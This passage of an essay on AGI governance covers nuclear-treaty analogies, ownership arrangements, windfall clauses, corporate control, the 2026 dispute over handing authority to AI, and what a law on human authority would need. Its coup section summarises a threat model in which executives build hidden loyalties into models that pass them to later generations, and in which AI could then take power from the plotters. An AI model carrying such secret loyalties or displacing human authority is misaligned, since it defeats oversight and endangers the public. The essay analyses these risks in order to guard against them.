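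Critics think the differences matter more. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, by Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the British think tank Chatham House, made this case in 2023. Most obviously, a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is rare, hard to make and radioactive, while anyone can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives. Physics also fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and the IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark, but there is no such fixed benchmark for computation.

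Chips partly address this objection because they are scarce, hard to make and countable, like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. But few businesses need such centrifuges, while thousands rent AI chips for ordinary work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons may be a better model because its inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants that make legitimate products. Its treaty also lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice. No government used that right in the treaty's first 25 years, which suggests that states hesitate to accuse one another even when the rules allow it.

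The nuclear system has also failed in ways that an AI agency could repeat. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited. They missed it because they checked only the material Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider inspection powers, but only in countries that agreed to them. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, three years after Russia stopped taking part. A country that left an AI treaty with thousands of chips and a nearly finished model might need only months to build what the treaty forbade.

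Fairness is another difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while other members forgo them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. An AI treaty that froze development at today's level would similarly preserve the American and Chinese lead. India, France and the Gulf states would want something in exchange, such as guaranteed access to the best permitted models.

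A treaty is still possible, but these problems weaken the argument that governments can copy one from the nuclear age when they need it. Nuclear inspectors had decades after the first bombs to improve their methods, whereas methods for AGI would have to work before anyone built the system they were meant to prevent. Governments could prepare without signing anything by registering large data centres, paying engineers to attack prototype monitoring devices, and practising inspections among allies. The United States and China could also add to their dialogue a joint test of such a device on a small group of chips, which would reveal no secrets about either country's models.

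## Who may build and control AGI

An AGI could make its company's chief executive more powerful than most governments even if inspectors had confirmed that the company had tested it, contained it and protected its weights. Safety rules are mostly meant to stop a model from doing things its owner doesn't want, and they put far fewer limits on what the owner can tell it to do.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which an AGI able to dominate humanity is dangerous whether it pursues its own goals or faithfully pursues those of the few people who control it. The paper concludes, "Plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power."

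Today, a very large project needs many people to agree to help. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. It also notes that no company earns even 1% of world output. The owner of an AGI could replace most of a workforce like Amazon's, keep the money it would have spent on wages, and pursue a project without persuading workers that it was right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing huge numbers of patents or by influencing regulation.

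Power could also shift without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy and the state bit by bit as AI takes over their work. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content.

### Four arrangements

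| Arrangement | Who gives the system orders | Who can refuse | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under regulation | Executives, and customers within limits the company sets | Directors, staff and the regulator | Executives replace the staff, or the government punishes a company that refuses |
| National government project | The head of government or an appointed official | The legislature, courts and project staff | One faction controls the only advanced system |
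| Joint international laboratory | A council of member governments | Any member with a veto | The members deadlock, or the host country takes over |
| Many developers with open models | Anyone with enough chips | Each developer, but only for itself | Someone misuses a model that nobody can recall |

The United States is closest to having private companies under regulation, though the regulation is thin. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for rules on frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). With several companies, each can refuse an order it considers wrong, but a refusal achieves little if a competitor accepts. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government responded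 by shutting the company out of federal contracts, and OpenAI quickly made a deal of its own. (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its contract had similar limits.)

A national project could end the race between domestic companies and provide much better security. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safeguards for one, including board-approved limits on how much authority AI systems may have over research. The paper notes that a government could gain the control needed for such a project without literally nationalising any company. It also warns that a careless project could damage national security more than private development does. A real advantage of government control is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. However, a president who controlled the only AGI might be able to prevent the next election.

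A joint laboratory would give other countries a say. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each promised not to use an atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. A year later Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation, and Britain had to build its own bomb. A veto in a joint AGI project would be similarly fragile if one member had all the chips on its territory.

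In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented "personal superintelligence" for everyone as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But giving everyone the same model doesn't give them equal power, because a company with a million chips can run 10,000 times as many copies as a university with 100. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold those who control AI to account and contest their decisions.

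Letting several regulated companies build AGI is probably the best of these arrangements for now, mainly because governments can change course later. They could merge the companies into a national or joint project if the race became too dangerous. Breaking up a national project would be much harder, and nobody can recall published weights.

### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has the most detailed account of how control of AI could become control of a country. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, which is well beyond the systems of 2025. The argument has five steps:

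1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI could do these people's jobs. By 2030 a leading company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies.
3. Leaders could make these systems loyal to themselves, either openly or in secret. A chief executive could tell AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to later ones.
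4. A few people might also keep the best systems for themselves, so that nobody else could detect the loyalty or match their abilities.
5. These people could then take control of military robots, hack them, or secretly build their own. They might not need many, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of it.

After such a coup, strikes and protests would have little effect, because the new rulers wouldn't need the strikers. If developers solve the problem of making AI follow instructions, the plotters get obedient systems, but even without a solution they may succeed briefly before losing power to the AI.

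Forethought wants developers to train their models to obey the law, refuse to help with coups and refuse to insert hidden loyalties. Independent auditors would need access to the model's internals, training data and code to look for such loyalties. Security would have to stop senior executives as well as outsiders, for example by requiring several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. A company could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training, so that others could detect later changes.

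Governments would write these duties into laws and contracts. They would also buy military AI from several independent developers and make sure no single person commanded enough of it to stage a coup. Legislators from all major parties would learn what the most advanced systems can do. Forethought accepts that information about some abilities is too dangerous to publish, but would share it with auditors, public safety institutes and more than one branch of government.

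The state frontier AI laws would probably not cover a model's secret loyalty. Their definition of catastrophic risk might not include a model helping its developer's chief executive seize power, because a human would be directing it.

Critics can object that someone powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that a president can't rewrite a supplier's contract terms alone, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The second point is more persuasive, because a determined president can pressure a supplier, as Anthropic found.

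A robot soldier trained to refuse illegal orders has to judge what is legal. If a president and a court disagree during a constitutional crisis, the robot's training could determine which of them wins. Forethought says it doesn't know how such systems should behave in these cases. Leaving the judgment to human officers avoids the problem only as long as the army still needs them.

Power might also stay spread out without special measures. 80,000 Hours suggests that competition could keep the best models on sale to everyone and cheaper methods could increase the number of leading companies. The small gap between the best closed and open models in 2026 supports this view. But a lead of a few months would matter much more if AI took over AI research and progress accelerated.

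Some people think concentrated power could be safer, because a single project has nobody to race against. 80,000 Hours lists this among the arguments against working to prevent concentration of power, along with the danger that such work could backfire. For example, a president could cite the risk of a coup as a reason to put political allies in charge of AI companies.

Forethought relies on scenarios, which can't establish how likely a coup is. Its historical evidence is mixed, since more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010 but almost none in mature democracies. Still, requiring several people to approve access to a model takes little effort and also protects against spies and careless employees.

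### Sharing the money

A *windfall clause* is a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it in 2020. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a company promises 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of that amount and 20% of any profit above it. If the company earned $2.4 trillion in a year, it would owe:

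1% × $1.08 trillion + 20% × $1.2 trillion ≈ $251 billion

That is about $30 for each person on Earth. The main attraction of such a promise is that it costs a company almost nothing to make today. But unless the promise is an enforceable contract, a company that became rich enough to owe the money could refuse to pay it.

A government could instead own part of the company. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, which they could pay in shares. If the public kept those shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years. Public ownership gives citizens a lasting income, but it also gives the government a financial reason to regulate the company lightly.

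Ordinary taxes on profits need no new institutions, and a legislature can raise them once it sees how large the profits are. These taxes mostly benefit the countries that collect them, so most of the world would depend on foreign aid or on a promise like the windfall clause. None of these instruments gives the public a say in what the AGI does, even if people receive generous dividends from the company that owns it.

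### Who controls the companies

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. It began as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit company with capped returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the caps. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed a revised restructuring that October.

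The restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, formally in charge. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop a release, and on safety and security questions the directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits and instead gave the foundation about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI became far more valuable than its early investors expected, the nonprofit would have received nearly all of the excess under the old structure, but would receive perhaps a quarter under the new one, or somewhat more with the extra shares.

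Formal powers may not be enough, however. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company couldn't operate without its staff. If AI did most of the research, employees would lose the leverage they could use to protect or stop a chief executive.

Anthropic created a trust in 2023 to elect a majority of its directors, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace any director who opposes him. A law could set a minimum standard for all AGI developers, such as having independent directors who can stop a training run and whom the chief executive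 can't dismiss.

### The dispute of November 2026

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). When he published the lecture on November 18, he said the views were his own.

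A week later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

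Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios stood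 by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safeguards improved and people's abilities grew. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents competition between companies as one protection against concentrated power. Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

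Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development in an essay. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

The two sides agree more than the headlines suggested. Both oppose handing government to AI, and both sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but many small tasks can add up to governing. If an AI system drafts a ministry's budget, forecasts the effects of each option and answers the minister's questions about them, the minister may sign the budget without having decided much of what is in it.

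### What a law on human authority would have to specify

A law that required only "human control" would settle little, because nearly everyone in the dispute could claim to comply already. The law would first have to list the decisions it reserves for people, probably including using lethal force, imprisoning someone, declaring an emergency, and letting an AI system change its own training or monitoring. Each would need careful wording, as Bessent's two versions of the American and Chinese understanding on military AI showed.

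The law would also have to define what counts as deciding. European data protection law already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so adding a human signature doesn't always satisfy the law. A legislature could go further and require that the official have enough time, an independent source of information and a practical way to say no. An official who must review 960 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, which is too little to check anything complicated.

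Some decisions can't wait for a person. A system defending a power grid against hackers may have to respond within milliseconds. Officials could authorise certain responses in advance, set limits on them and review what the system did afterwards. They would also have to keep enough trained staff to run the grid without the system, or they would have little practical ability to switch it off.

The law would need to name who holds the authority, because requiring a human to decide doesn't protect against a human who wants too much power. It could require two people who don't report to each other to approve the most serious decisions, and specify whose order the system must follow if a court and a president disagree. Records that the operator can't alter would let an outside body check who made each decision and what information they used. Penalties would have to apply to officials and executives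 who let the AI make a decision reserved for humans, even if they did so because it usually decided better.
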